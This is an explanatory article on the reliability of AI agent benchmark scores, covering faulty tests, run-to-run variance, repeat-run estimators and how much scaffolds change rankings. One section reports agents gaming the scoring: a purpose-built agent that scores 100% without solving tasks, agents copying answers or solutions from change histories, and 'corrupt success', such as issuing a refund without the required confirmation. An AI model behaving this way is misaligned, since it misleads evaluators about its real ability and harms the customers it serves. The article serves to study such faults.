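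*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents at a command line, although people and language models had reviewed the tasks before release and the designers had tried to cheat on them. On one task, the tests required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, which the instructions didn't mention. After the repairs, the scores of 19 agents changed by up to 12 percentage points. On five tasks, success rates rose from 15% or less to more than 50%, largely because the old tests had failed valid solutions.

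Whether an audit finds scores too high or too low depends partly on what it examines. OpenAI examined problems that a strong model kept failing and found mostly tests that were too strict, while Zhang and colleagues submitted deliberately faulty work and found mostly tests that were too lenient. A buyer therefore can't correct a published score by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

### Passing the check without doing the task

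Some scoring faults allow an agent to get a high score without attempting the work. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that researchers built an agent that scored 100% on six benchmarks without solving any tasks. They designed it to exploit weaknesses in the scoring, so the result shows that this is possible but not that ordinary agents do it.

Ordinary agents also sometimes copy answers instead of working them out. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) reports hand-labelled records of 53 attempts at science problems. In 38 of them the agent copied the answer from a source, in 12 it worked the answer out, and in three it relied on memory. The labelling was meant to validate an automatic detector, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. On SWE-Bench Pro, some models copied solutions from the projects' own change histories, according to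 The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The testing company Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its rankings for this reason.

An agent can also complete a task but break the rules, for example by returning Mei Davis's bottle without asking her to confirm. Cao, Driouich and Thomas, cited in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), call this "corrupt success" and found it in 27% to 78% of reported successes. Whether it matters depends on the job, since a shop may forgive a missing confirmation on a refund but a bank can't overlook a skipped identity check.

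Reading the full record of an attempt can expose both kinds of problem, but the records are long. Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) say in *AgentLens* that people find grading them exhausting and make mistakes. Their benchmark for coding assistants combines file checks and software tests with model graders that review the whole session. In small, informal trials, the model graders seemed to them to agree with people at least as well as people agreed with each other, though they don't consider this conclusive.

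### Code that passes the tests but that maintainers reject

Open-source software allows a direct comparison between automatic and expert verdicts, because the maintainers who run a project routinely decide whether to accept other people's code. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches written by AI. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They could accept it or request changes, giving a reason for any request.

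The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had accepted years before, and accepted 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests, compared with 35 points before it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

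Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the bug or broke other code, so the automatic score was wrong about them even by its own standard. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to check. A high score is therefore evidence that an agent can often fix a bug, but not that a project could accept its code without review.

METR lists several limitations. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after the first review. The maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks. The newest model tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, and current agents may write tidier code. An earlier METR comparison covered only 18 tasks and one model, with METR's own staff as reviewers.

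### Do experts agree well enough to be the standard?

The maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that had already been accepted, so their verdicts aren't a perfect standard either. Projects' conventions may have changed since those patches were accepted, and a different maintainer may have made the original decision. METR suspects that subjectivity matters most at the last stage of a decision, because the maintainers considered the average human patch about 90% of the way to being acceptable.

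OpenAI's GDPval measures agreement between experts more directly. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, collected tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal document or building a revenue forecast. For a subset of 220 tasks, professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. A comparison took over an hour on average. The grader gave 1 if the model's work was better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the human's was better. The agreement between two grades of the same piece of work is:

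agreement = 1 − |first grade − second grade|

Average agreement was 65.7% between an expert and an automatic grader that OpenAI built on GPT-5, compared with 70.8% between two experts. If one expert preferred the model's work and another called it a tie, that counted as 50% agreement.

The automatic grader agreed with experts almost as well as a second expert did, but its advantage over chance was only about two-thirds to three-quarters as large. Two people tossing a coin would agree half the time, or 56% if they also chose ties at random, as often as each of the other grades. The grader agreed less well with experts on work by OpenAI's own more capable models, and Patwardhan and colleagues point to evidence that models often favour their own answers. They do not consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

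Agreement of 71% between experts may still be good enough, because a majority vote can be more accurate than a single expert. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, that there are no ties, and that each expert is right with probability p, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this to 0.708 gives p = 0.82, and a majority of three such experts would be right about 92% of the time. On the same assumptions, the automatic grader would be right 74% of the time, and running it three times would not help wherever it repeats the same mistake. Real comparisons vary in difficulty and experts share some biases, so a real panel would gain less from voting.

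Agreement is lower in some fields. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) asked experts to choose the better of two AI-written research reports. Two experts agreed 58% of the time, and a model agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, but the study included only ten pairs of reports. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, the highest and lowest marks that reviewers gave the same answer differed by 23.9 points on average. A model's average mark was almost identical to the reviewers'. But its marks for whether the legal result was correct correlated with theirs at 0.76 for answers written by people and only 0.62 for answers written by models, the kind it would have to mark in a test of AI.

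So in many fields, one expert's judgment of one piece of work is a poor standard. The average judgment of several experts over many tasks is much better, for the same reason that an OSCE with many examiners is more reliable than a long case with two.

Errors in an automatic test don't average out like this. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) gives the example of a program that marks answers to "What is the capital of France?" by searching for the word "Paris". It accepts "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time, with no second examiner to object. Automatic scoring removes the differences between examiners but relies on the judgement of whoever wrote the test, much as the formula for CCS preserves the opinions of the experts who rated the first candidates. That person's mistakes affect every agent, but the agents that happen to solve a task in an unexpected way lose the most. However,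 anyone with access to the test can find such a mistake, correct it and score all the agents again, as the repairs to Terminal-Bench showed.

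## Does the same agent get the same score twice?

An agent usually does not get the same score twice, even when the task environment resets to exactly the same state. In *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (2026), Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues gave agents a computer model of a solar plant whose controller settings made it unstable. An agent could revise four settings up to five times, and the researchers used a fixed set of eight simulated tests to check whether the repair had worked. The same settings always got the same verdict, but Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired the model in nine of ten sessions and ran out of revisions in the other. Two larger Anthropic models each succeeded in all ten. That is weak evidence that they are more dependable, since an agent with a 90% chance of success in each session would still have a 35% chance of ten successes in a row.

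Making an environment resettable takes some engineering. For *SaaS-Bench* (2026), Shi, Li and colleagues ran 23 real business applications on their own machines. They fixed the software versions, configuration files, starting data and start-up scripts, and restored everything before each task so that one agent's edits couldn't affect the next agent.

Researchers can reset the environment, give an agent the same task ten times, and count how often it succeeds, because the agent normally remembers nothing of earlier attempts. Medical educators could rarely measure this kind of consistency, since a student who sees the same heart tracing twice may remember the first answer.

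### Ten runs of the same agents

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested this on the 500 coding problems in SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models, two scaffolds and two randomness settings into 12 configurations. They ran each configuration ten times on every problem, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

A configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, one agent built on the model Qwen3-32B solved 21.4% of the problems in its worst run and 26.4% in its best. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Bjarnason and colleagues report that most researchers run an agent only once per task and publish the result. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a developer who ran the test ten times and published only the best score would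 gain about 2.3 points on average.

Much of this variation comes from sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory every run is identical.

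In practice the runs still differ. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total. The order depends on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one is more probable. Every later token depends on the text so far, so the two runs may then diverge further.

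Bjarnason and colleagues traced one such case at temperature zero. The task was to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a framework for building websites. Two runs of the same agent began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. In the first run, the model then wrote that it would search for the class, searched a single file, and ended up putting the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it wrote that it would check Django's source code, searched a whole directory, and solved the task.

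Temperature zero delayed these splits but did not make scores more repeatable. For one agent, the median position of the first differing token moved from the 5th to the 56th, still very early in a long record. The standard deviation of the scores stayed the same or rose in all six comparisons. The setting also cut one model's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4% in one of the scaffolds. A tester who chose temperature zero for reproducibility would therefore have tested that model in a weaker configuration than its developers recommend.

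### Timing and computing resources

The scores of agents that operate a screen also depend on timing. A video game can move on while the model works out its next action, and the character may fall off a platform in the meantime. In *GameWorld* (2026), Ouyang, Hu and colleagues pause the game during this time so that scores reflect the agent's decisions rather than the speed of its server. They also offer a version that keeps running, which is less controlled but necessary for anyone who wants an agent to work in real time.

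The speed at which a computer returns screenshots can change an agent's behaviour. In *CUA-Speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on desktop tasks with two screenshot systems. The ordinary system takes two or three seconds to return a screenshot after each action, and the fast one takes at most 28 milliseconds. With the fast system, the agent opened a "Save As" window but received a screenshot taken before the window had appeared, so it had to ask for another. Its average time per task rose from 89.5 seconds with the ordinary system to 99.0 with the fast one. The average score hardly changed, but the number of tasks it completed in all five runs fell from 42 to 40 out of 50.

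Memory and processing power also affect an agent's score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports an experiment that varied both on the command-line test Terminal-Bench. The gap in scores between the set-ups with the most and least resources was larger than the few percentage points that often separate leading models on such tests. ZenML's summary of the work, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), reports that the experiment compared six set-ups and the gap was six points.

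Extra resources, up to about three times the amount a task specified, mainly prevented failures unrelated to the agent's ability, such as a crash when a program briefly needed more memory. Beyond that, they helped agents solve problems they could not solve before. A tester can treat the first effect as noise and remove it, but the second changes the test, because an agent with plenty of memory can use methods that would fail on a smaller machine. Two developers who publish scores from different machines may therefore have used different tests, even if the tests have the same name.

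*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which asks agents to make scientific programs run faster, gives an extreme example of how much the machine can matter. An agent had rewritten a program to divide its work between processors. By default, the program tried to use all 192 processors it detected on the host computer, and it took 11 minutes. Limited to four threads (streams of work that can run at the same time), it took 1.5 seconds. In a test with a ten-minute limit, that setting alone would determine whether the program passed.

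The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since adopted Anthropic's method for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more resources than needed, then chose a level that did not affect the scores, and gave every task an eight-hour limit. They also changed how they number versions. If the first number changes, testers have to run their agents again. If the second changes, they only need to regrade the old attempts, and if the third changes, old scores remain valid.

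Some tasks can't be run at all. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. If an agent solved 334 of those 477, or 70%, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the missing 23 it would have solved.

### Changing websites and hosted models

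A test that uses live websites can change even when its maintainers do nothing. Zhu and colleagues found that such changes lowered one agent's score on OSWorld's browser tasks by 28 points, which is far more than ordinary variation between runs. Shi and colleagues avoided the problem by hosting the applications themselves. Aggarwal and colleagues checked which OSWorld tasks depended on the internet before choosing theirs. Both approaches make scores easier to compare over time, but neither tests how an agent copes when a real website changes.

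The model itself may also change. Many agents use models that run only on the provider's servers, and a provider can alter the model or the software that serves it while keeping the same name. An outside tester can't inspect the model to rule this out. Ten runs on one afternoon may agree closely, but they won't reveal a change made the following week. Recording the date and exact version of the model helps, as does rerunning an older agent whenever a new one is tested. If the older agent's score has moved by more than chance would explain, something other than the new agent has changed.

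Providers' safety systems can also affect a score. Liu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5 on 32 tasks, and Anthropic's safety system stopped three of the runs because it classified them as cybersecurity or biology work. The agent scored 59.4% if those runs counted as failures and 65.6% on the other 29 tasks. In Anthropic's own coding tool, an older Claude model would normally have taken over the flagged requests, but the researchers sent every request to the model under test. A company that deploys the agent in the usual way would therefore get a mixture of models under one name. Counting the stopped runs as failures is fairer for judging whether the model can complete those tasks without a substitute than for measuring its programming skill.

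The scoring can vary as well. *Accelerate Bench* scores an agent by the share of running time it saves, and timings differ slightly whenever a program runs. To separate this from variation in the agent's work, Liu and colleagues scored GPT-6 Astra's finished programs twice more. The standard deviation of the overall score was about 1.5 points between these repeat scorings, compared with 2.5 points between three independent runs of the agent. Squaring these figures gives the variances, so the scoring accounted for about a third of the variance between runs, though that share is very uncertain because there were only three runs. Some programs changed from correct to incorrect when they were scored again, mostly because the scoring software drew new test data and the programs' numerical errors were close to the permitted limit.

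### The pass@k and pass^k estimators

An average score doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. Testers can find out by using repeated runs to estimate pass@k (at least one success in k attempts) and pass^k (k successes out of k). If an agent succeeds in c of m runs of a task, the estimates for that task are:

- pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

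C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero if b is larger than a. The formulas give two shares of all the possible sets of k runs from the m that took place: the share with at least one success and the share with only successes. The tester then averages each share over all the tasks.

For example, if an agent succeeds in nine of ten runs, the ten runs form 45 pairs. Both runs succeed in 36 of these pairs, so pass^2 is 0.8. No pair contains two failures, so pass@2 is 1. With k = 1, both formulas give the success rate, 0.9.

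Two imaginary agents show why the difference matters. Agent A has a 90% chance of success each time it attempts any task, independent of its other attempts. Agent B always solves the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass^8 | 0.9⁸ = 0.43 | 0.90 |
| pass@8 | More than 0.99 | 0.90 |

B scores much higher on pass^8, and its score would be identical in every run. But a shop might still prefer A for jobs where software can tell whether an attempt succeeded, as with some coding tasks, because A can keep trying until it succeeds. Trying again never helps B. On the other hand, the shop could learn which requests B can't handle and send them to its staff, whereas A might fail any customer. Extra attempts are also little use for tasks like returning Mei Davis's water bottle, because a wrong refund has already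 gone through by the time anybody notices. For such work, pass@k makes an agent look better than it is.

Real agents fall between these extremes. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of problems on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5) but only 15.5% all five times (pass^5), which is less than half of its average score. A stronger agent in the same study averaged 63.5% and had a pass^5 of 49.1%, about three-quarters of its average.

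### Why some agents' scores vary less

In the computer-use study by Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra's results on individual tasks were far more consistent. They ran it five times on 50 OSWorld tasks at a low reasoning setting. Its average score, including partial credit, was 90.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. On average, it fully completed 87.2% of the tasks. It completed 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none, giving a pass^5 of 84% and a pass@5 of 88%.

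The standard deviation of 1.8 points looks no better than the median of 1.5 in the coding study. But the coding study had ten times as many tasks, and chance successes and failures cancel out more fully over a larger number. If tasks succeed or fail independently of one another, the standard deviation of a single run's score is:

√[(pass^1 − pass^2) / N]

N is the number of tasks. The formula follows from the variance of one attempt, which is p(1 − p), or p − p², for a task with success chance p. The average of p over the tasks is pass^1, the average success rate, and the average of p² is pass^2. For the imaginary agents above, 500 tasks would give a standard deviation of 1.3 points for A and zero for B.

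By this formula, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks corresponds to about 4.7 points on 50 similar tasks, well above Astra's 1.8. Astra's 1.8 comes entirely from one run, which scored 87.62% while the other four each scored 91.62%. Four points on a 50-task test equal two tasks, so the only two tasks whose results ever varied must both have failed in that run. Five runs are too few to tell whether such a run happens one time in five or one time in 50.

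Several differences between the studies could explain the contrast. Astra is newer and more capable than the three models in the coding study, and most of the desktop tasks were well within its ability. Tasks that an agent almost always solves add little variation. The desktop tasks were also short, taking Astra about six rounds of actions on average, which leaves less room for a small early difference to grow. Aggarwal and colleagues also used standardised virtual machines and retried runs that failed because of infrastructure problems. Because the studies differ in all these ways at once, comparing them can't show which difference matters most.

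A capable agent's score isn't necessarily repeatable. *Accelerate Bench* also tested GPT-6 Astra, this time with a higher reasoning setting and up to eight hours for each task, and reported a standard deviation of 2.5 points. This figure isn't directly comparable with the one for desktop tasks, because Liu and colleagues had only 32 tasks and awarded graded marks for speed. But it shows that the same model's score can shift by several points on longer and more open-ended work.

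Weak agents can be consistent too. Ouyang and colleagues ran four agents ten times each on 170 game tasks. The agents succeeded on about 13% of the tasks, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.4 points. Their scores were stable largely because they failed most of the tasks every time. A small standard deviation therefore indicates that a score is precise, but it doesn't measure how good the agent is.

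### How many runs are enough?

Suppose two agents each take a test once, and each agent's score has a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points. The standard deviation of the difference between their scores is 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. Two equally good agents would differ by less than 1.96 times this amount, or about 4.2 points, in 95% of such comparisons, so a difference must be at least that large to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

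Averaging several runs reduces the threshold. With n runs of each agent, it is:

1.96 × σ × √(2/n)

where σ is the run-to-run standard deviation. For ten runs of each agent, the threshold falls from 4.2 points to about 1.3. A lead of two points would be unconvincing between single runs but fairly strong evidence between averages of ten.

Someone planning a test needs more runs than this suggests. If one agent really is 1.3 points better, the observed difference will be below 1.3 about half the time, and the tester will miss the improvement. Bjarnason and colleagues therefore calculate how many runs of each agent would detect a real difference of Δ points 80% of the time:

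n ≥ 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ]²

The 1.96 limits the risk of mistaking chance for a real difference, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. For σ = 1.5 and Δ = 2, the formula gives 8.8, so each agent needs nine runs. The table uses the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in their study.

| Real difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
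|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |
| 10 points | 1 run | 1 run | 1 run |

A tester who wants to detect a difference half as large needs four times as many runs, which soon becomes expensive. Aggarwal and colleagues put the cost of running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 once through a demanding computer-use benchmark at about $4,000, so 36 runs of that one agent would cost about $144,000. But few buyers need to detect a one-point difference, and a single run of each agent is enough to reveal a very large one.

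A buyer who sees only one published score per agent can't calculate σ, but can work out an upper limit for it. The variation is greatest when an agent has a 50% chance of passing each task. On 500 tasks scored as pass or fail, that gives a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so a lead of more than about 6.2 points between single runs is unlikely to be due to chance. On 50 tasks, this cautious threshold is almost 20 points. Both figures assume that tasks fail independently, and a server fault that ruins many tasks in one run would break that assumption.

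All these calculations hold the task set and the scaffold fixed, so they can't show which agent would do better on 500 new problems.

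## Does a ranking of agents survive new tasks and new scaffolds?

Most buyers want the winner of a test to win on other tasks of the same kind too, and a company that puts the winning model into its own scaffold wants it to stay ahead there. Simulators make it much easier to tell whether a ranking holds on new tasks, because they can run so many. It is harder to tell whether a ranking holds in a new scaffold, because leaderboards seldom run the same models in more than two or three scaffolds.

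### Does success on one task predict success on another?

Success on one task predicts success on another no better for agents than for doctors. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) used results from eight benchmarks to calculate how strongly success on one task correlated with success on another across agents. The average correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.30. The corresponding figure for the Australasian physicians' long cases was about 0.36.

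The third column below applies the Spearman–Brown formula to five of these averages.

| Benchmark | Average correlation between tasks | Tasks needed for a reliability of 0.80 | Tasks in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web (live websites) | 0.03 | About 130 | 300 |
| τ-bench, airline | 0.08 | 46 | 50 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 0.15 | 23 | 165 |
| SWE-bench Verified, small version | 0.29 | 10 | 50 |
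| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.30 | 10 | 89 |

Case specificity only partly explains the low correlations. Most of these benchmarks recorded one attempt per task, so luck also weakened the correlations. Any tasks with faulty scoring weakened them further. Terminal-Bench averaged five attempts, which may be one reason its correlation was higher.

The remedy is to sample situations broadly, as *Script Concordance Tests*, a guide to writing a type of medical examination, recommends for testing doctors. According to the table, all five benchmarks have enough tasks to rank the agents in Ndzomga's data.

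### Ranking agents and ranking models

The candidate in those figures is a complete agent, meaning one model in one scaffold. Many people instead use leaderboards to compare models, often because they plan to use their own scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) uses generalisability theory to estimate how reliable 22 benchmarks are for comparing agents and for comparing models.

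Their main data come from the nine benchmarks on Princeton's agent leaderboard, with 29,923 attempts by 54 models in 13 scaffolds. They counted one model at two reasoning settings as two. The other 13 benchmarks contributed only a few tasks each, so the researchers used them only to check a result about combining benchmarks.

The statistical model adds up several influences on the log-odds of success, which is the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Three of these are the difficulty of the task, the quality of the AI model and the quality of the scaffold. The others come from combinations, because an AI model may be unusually good at one task, and a scaffold may suit some tasks or AI models better than others. The analysis estimates how much each influence varies.

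A good match between model and scaffold is useful to someone choosing a complete agent, so it counts as a real difference between agents. It counts as error when ranking models, because the model would lose the advantage in another scaffold. The reliability of the agent ranking therefore differs widely from that of the model ranking, even though both are calculated from the same attempts.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Ranking agents | Ranking models | Ranking models with unlimited tasks |
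|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing published results) | 45 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 102 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| τ-bench, airline | 50 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Verified, small version | 50 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| GAIA | 165 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
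| AssistantBench (web research) | 33 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

All nine benchmarks rank agents reliably, but only two rank models with a reliability above 0.80. USACO and Online Mind2Web rank models poorly even though they have the most tasks.

Some of the estimates for models depend heavily on assumptions that the researchers made before they saw the data, because few models ran in both scaffolds. The USACO results cover 13 models in 14 combinations of model and scaffold, so only one model ran in both. On the small version of SWE-bench Verified, only two did.

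### Why more tasks can't remove scaffold effects

The formula for ranking models has the same form as the one for medical examinations, with models as the candidates, tasks as the cases and scaffolds as the examiners:

G = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/n + V(model × scaffold)/s + V(residual)/(n × s)]

Here n is the number of tasks and s the number of scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks the two terms that are divided by n. It does nothing to V(model × scaffold)/s, because every extra task runs in the same scaffolds and gives the same models the same advantage. With unlimited tasks, the formula becomes:

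G = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × scaffold)/s]

As an invented example, suppose that V(model) and V(model × scaffold) are both 10, V(model × task) is 20 and V(residual) is 40.

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Attempts per model | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.63 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.66 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | 0.67 |
| 25 | 4 | 100 | 0.73 |

With two scaffolds, the reliability can't exceed 10/(10 + 5), or 0.67. Using ten times as many tasks raises it by only 0.03, whereas halving the number of tasks and doubling the number of scaffolds raises it by 0.10 with the same number of attempts.

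The real benchmarks behave similarly. Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would improve the ranking of models by at most 0.10, on τ-bench's airline tasks. To compare models there, a developer would do better to add a scaffold than to write more tasks.

### How much do scaffolds change the order?

Hardy and colleagues also calculate inter-scaffold reliability, which indicates how well two scaffolds chosen at random would agree on the order of the same models on the same tasks. It resembles agreement between two examiners:

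[V(model) + V(model × task)/n] / [V(model) + V(model × task)/n + V(model × scaffold) + V(residual)/n]

In the invented example, 50 tasks give 0.49. The real estimates are very imprecise and range from 0.15 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.58) on Online Mind2Web to 0.85 (0.63 to 0.95) on CORE-Bench Hard.

A scaffold can hide differences between models. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) re-examined an extreme case, their own test in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The scaffold retried failed requests, fetched each page of results, removed duplicates and submitted the result, so the model had little left to decide. Two leading models each scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The researchers then handed those decisions to the models and compared the submitted records with the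 correct ones. Eight models now scored from 0 to 0.974 out of 1. Both changes were necessary, because the original scoring program had checked only the form of the answer.

Zhang and colleagues found that switching among τ-bench's own four scaffolds changed the ranking of the models and shifted the same model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1.

*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) finds a smaller role for scaffolds in data from two leaderboards. Across 166 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, the model appeared to account for 53% of the variance in agents' ability, the scaffold for 38% and the particular pairing of the two for 9%. However, 93 of the 111 models had run in only one scaffold, so the effects of model and scaffold are nearly impossible to separate. Among the 35 submissions where models and scaffolds overlapped properly, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%. On Terminal-Bench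 2.0, where 98 submissions overlapped, they were 91%, 5% and 4%.

Putting those shares into the formula for unlimited tasks gives a reliability of about 0.95 for ranking models, even with a single scaffold. Rankings also rarely reversed on SWE-bench Verified. When Bulut compared pairs of models run in the same two scaffolds, the better model changed in only two of 15 comparisons, both with small gaps. The combination of model and scaffold can still matter a great deal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in one company's scaffold, but GPT-4o solved only 26% of the problems in that scaffold, compared with 38% to 39% in two others.

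The two analyses disagree partly because they cover different models. Bulut's SWE-bench data span almost three years and include agents that solved from 0.4% to 79% of the problems. When models differ that much, a scaffold would have to be very unusual to reverse their order. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that reliability is lower when the models are similarly capable, however good the benchmark is. For instance, if the variance between models fell from 81 to 5 while the variance from model-scaffold pairings stayed at 5, the highest reliability possible with a single scaffold would fall from 0.94 to 0.50.

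Buyers usually choose among the top agents, whose scores can be very close. According to *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), the top agents on SWE-bench Verified solve the same 285 problems and fail the same 51, so only 164 of the 500 can distinguish them. The same model's score varied by as much as 29.8 points between scaffolds, more than the spread of the top thirty entries. The paper recommends publishing two or three tiers instead of exact ranks. That seems right for anyone choosing among the top models, but such caution isn't needed when comparing this year's best model with one from 2024.

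### The rest of the configuration

Besides a model and a scaffold, users choose what to tell the agent and how long to let it work. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran 432 configurations of a coding agent five times on each of four scientific tasks, such as predicting how RNA molecules fold. The configurations differed in model size, time limit, task information, use of written reasoning and instructions to check the answer.

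In 42% of cases, a configuration finished the task in some runs but not in others. On the three tasks suited to comparing scores, a single run had a reliability of 0.39. Excluding runs that did no better than a trivial answer raised this to 0.46. Reaching 0.80 would take about six runs of each configuration, or about five with those runs excluded.

These figures are much lower than the 0.94 to 0.99 that Hardy and colleagues report for complete agents, but they measure something different. Wiedmann and colleagues compared configurations on one task at a time, whereas a benchmark score averages 33 or more tasks, which cancels out much of the luck. Someone who needs an agent for one particular job is closer to the single-task case.

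The number of runs needed also depends on how much the candidates differ. The fourth task, a set of astronomy questions, would require 54 runs among the serious attempts, because nearly every configuration relied on the same weak specialist program and so they hardly differed.

For the three open-weight models in the main experiment, the information given to the agent affected scores more than model size did. In a repeat of the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit affected scores most. Extra time raised the average score of the largest open-weight model and lowered that of the smallest, partly because weaker attempts now finished and counted. A leaderboard that gives every agent the same short prompt and time limit may therefore be a poor guide for a company that supplies detailed instructions. The evidence comes from only four tasks in two sciences, although two smaller experiments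 with medical tasks gave similar results.

### Spreading tasks over several benchmarks

A ranking from one benchmark may not hold on another kind of work. Hardy and colleagues ranked models by their average score on each benchmark, then compared each pair of rankings using Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement that runs from −1 to 1. If there are no ties, the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings is (τ + 1)/2. The rankings on τ-bench's airline tasks and CORE-Bench Hard had a τ of 0.58, so about 79% of model pairs were in the same order. The rankings on the airline tasks and the small version of SWE-bench Verified had a τ of 0.02, which is no better than chance.

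For a claim about agents' work in general, it therefore helps to spread the same number of tasks over several benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues project that using all nine instead of one would raise the reliability of the ranking of models from about 0.44 to 0.75. The formula for unlimited tasks shows where most of the gain comes from:

G = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × benchmark)/b + V(model × scaffold)/s + V(model × benchmark × scaffold)/(b × s)]

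where b is the number of benchmarks. The researchers' estimates correspond to variances of about 0.61, 0.27, 0.13 and 0.30, in the order of the formula. With one benchmark and one scaffold, G is 0.61/1.31, or 0.47. With nine benchmarks it is 0.76, and running every model in a second scaffold as well would raise it to about 0.84.

Breadth can also save money. The full set of runs cost more than $47,000, but 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 for roughly $8,100. The 13 additional benchmarks showed the same general pattern. Hardy and colleagues also compared their combined ranking with four outside benchmarks and found an average τ of 0.79, versus 0.46 for a ranking by simple average score. Three of those comparisons involved only six or seven models, so the advantage could be due to chance.

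Estimating how well a ranking holds up across tasks and scaffolds requires many models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied generalisability theory to five models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks and obtained a coefficient of 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. That interval is compatible with either a useless ranking or a good one.

A retailer testing refund agents needs tasks that cover different products, policies and kinds of complaint, but has little reason to include programming contests. For such cases, *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes ranking agents on all but one group of tasks, then checking whether the ranking holds on the group left out. In its example, an agent's developers would check whether a ranking based on faults in industrial chillers also holds for hydraulic pumps.

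### Rankings and pass marks

A reliable ranking doesn't make a pass mark reliable. Suppose two agents score 84% and 78% on one set of tasks, and 74% and 68% on a harder set. The order is the same, but with a pass mark of 75%, both agents pass the first test and fail the second. A scaffold that lowers every model's score by ten points would have the same effect.

Hardy and colleagues measure the reliability of scores rather than ranks by adding three terms to the denominator of the formula for ranking models: V(task)/n, V(scaffold)/s and V(task × scaffold)/(n × s). This lowered reliability on all nine benchmarks, to nearly zero on several. They conclude that these data can't support absolute scores for models. Some pass marks are still usable, though. If all the models score about 80% and the pass mark is 40%, the decision is safe even though the scores barely distinguish the models.

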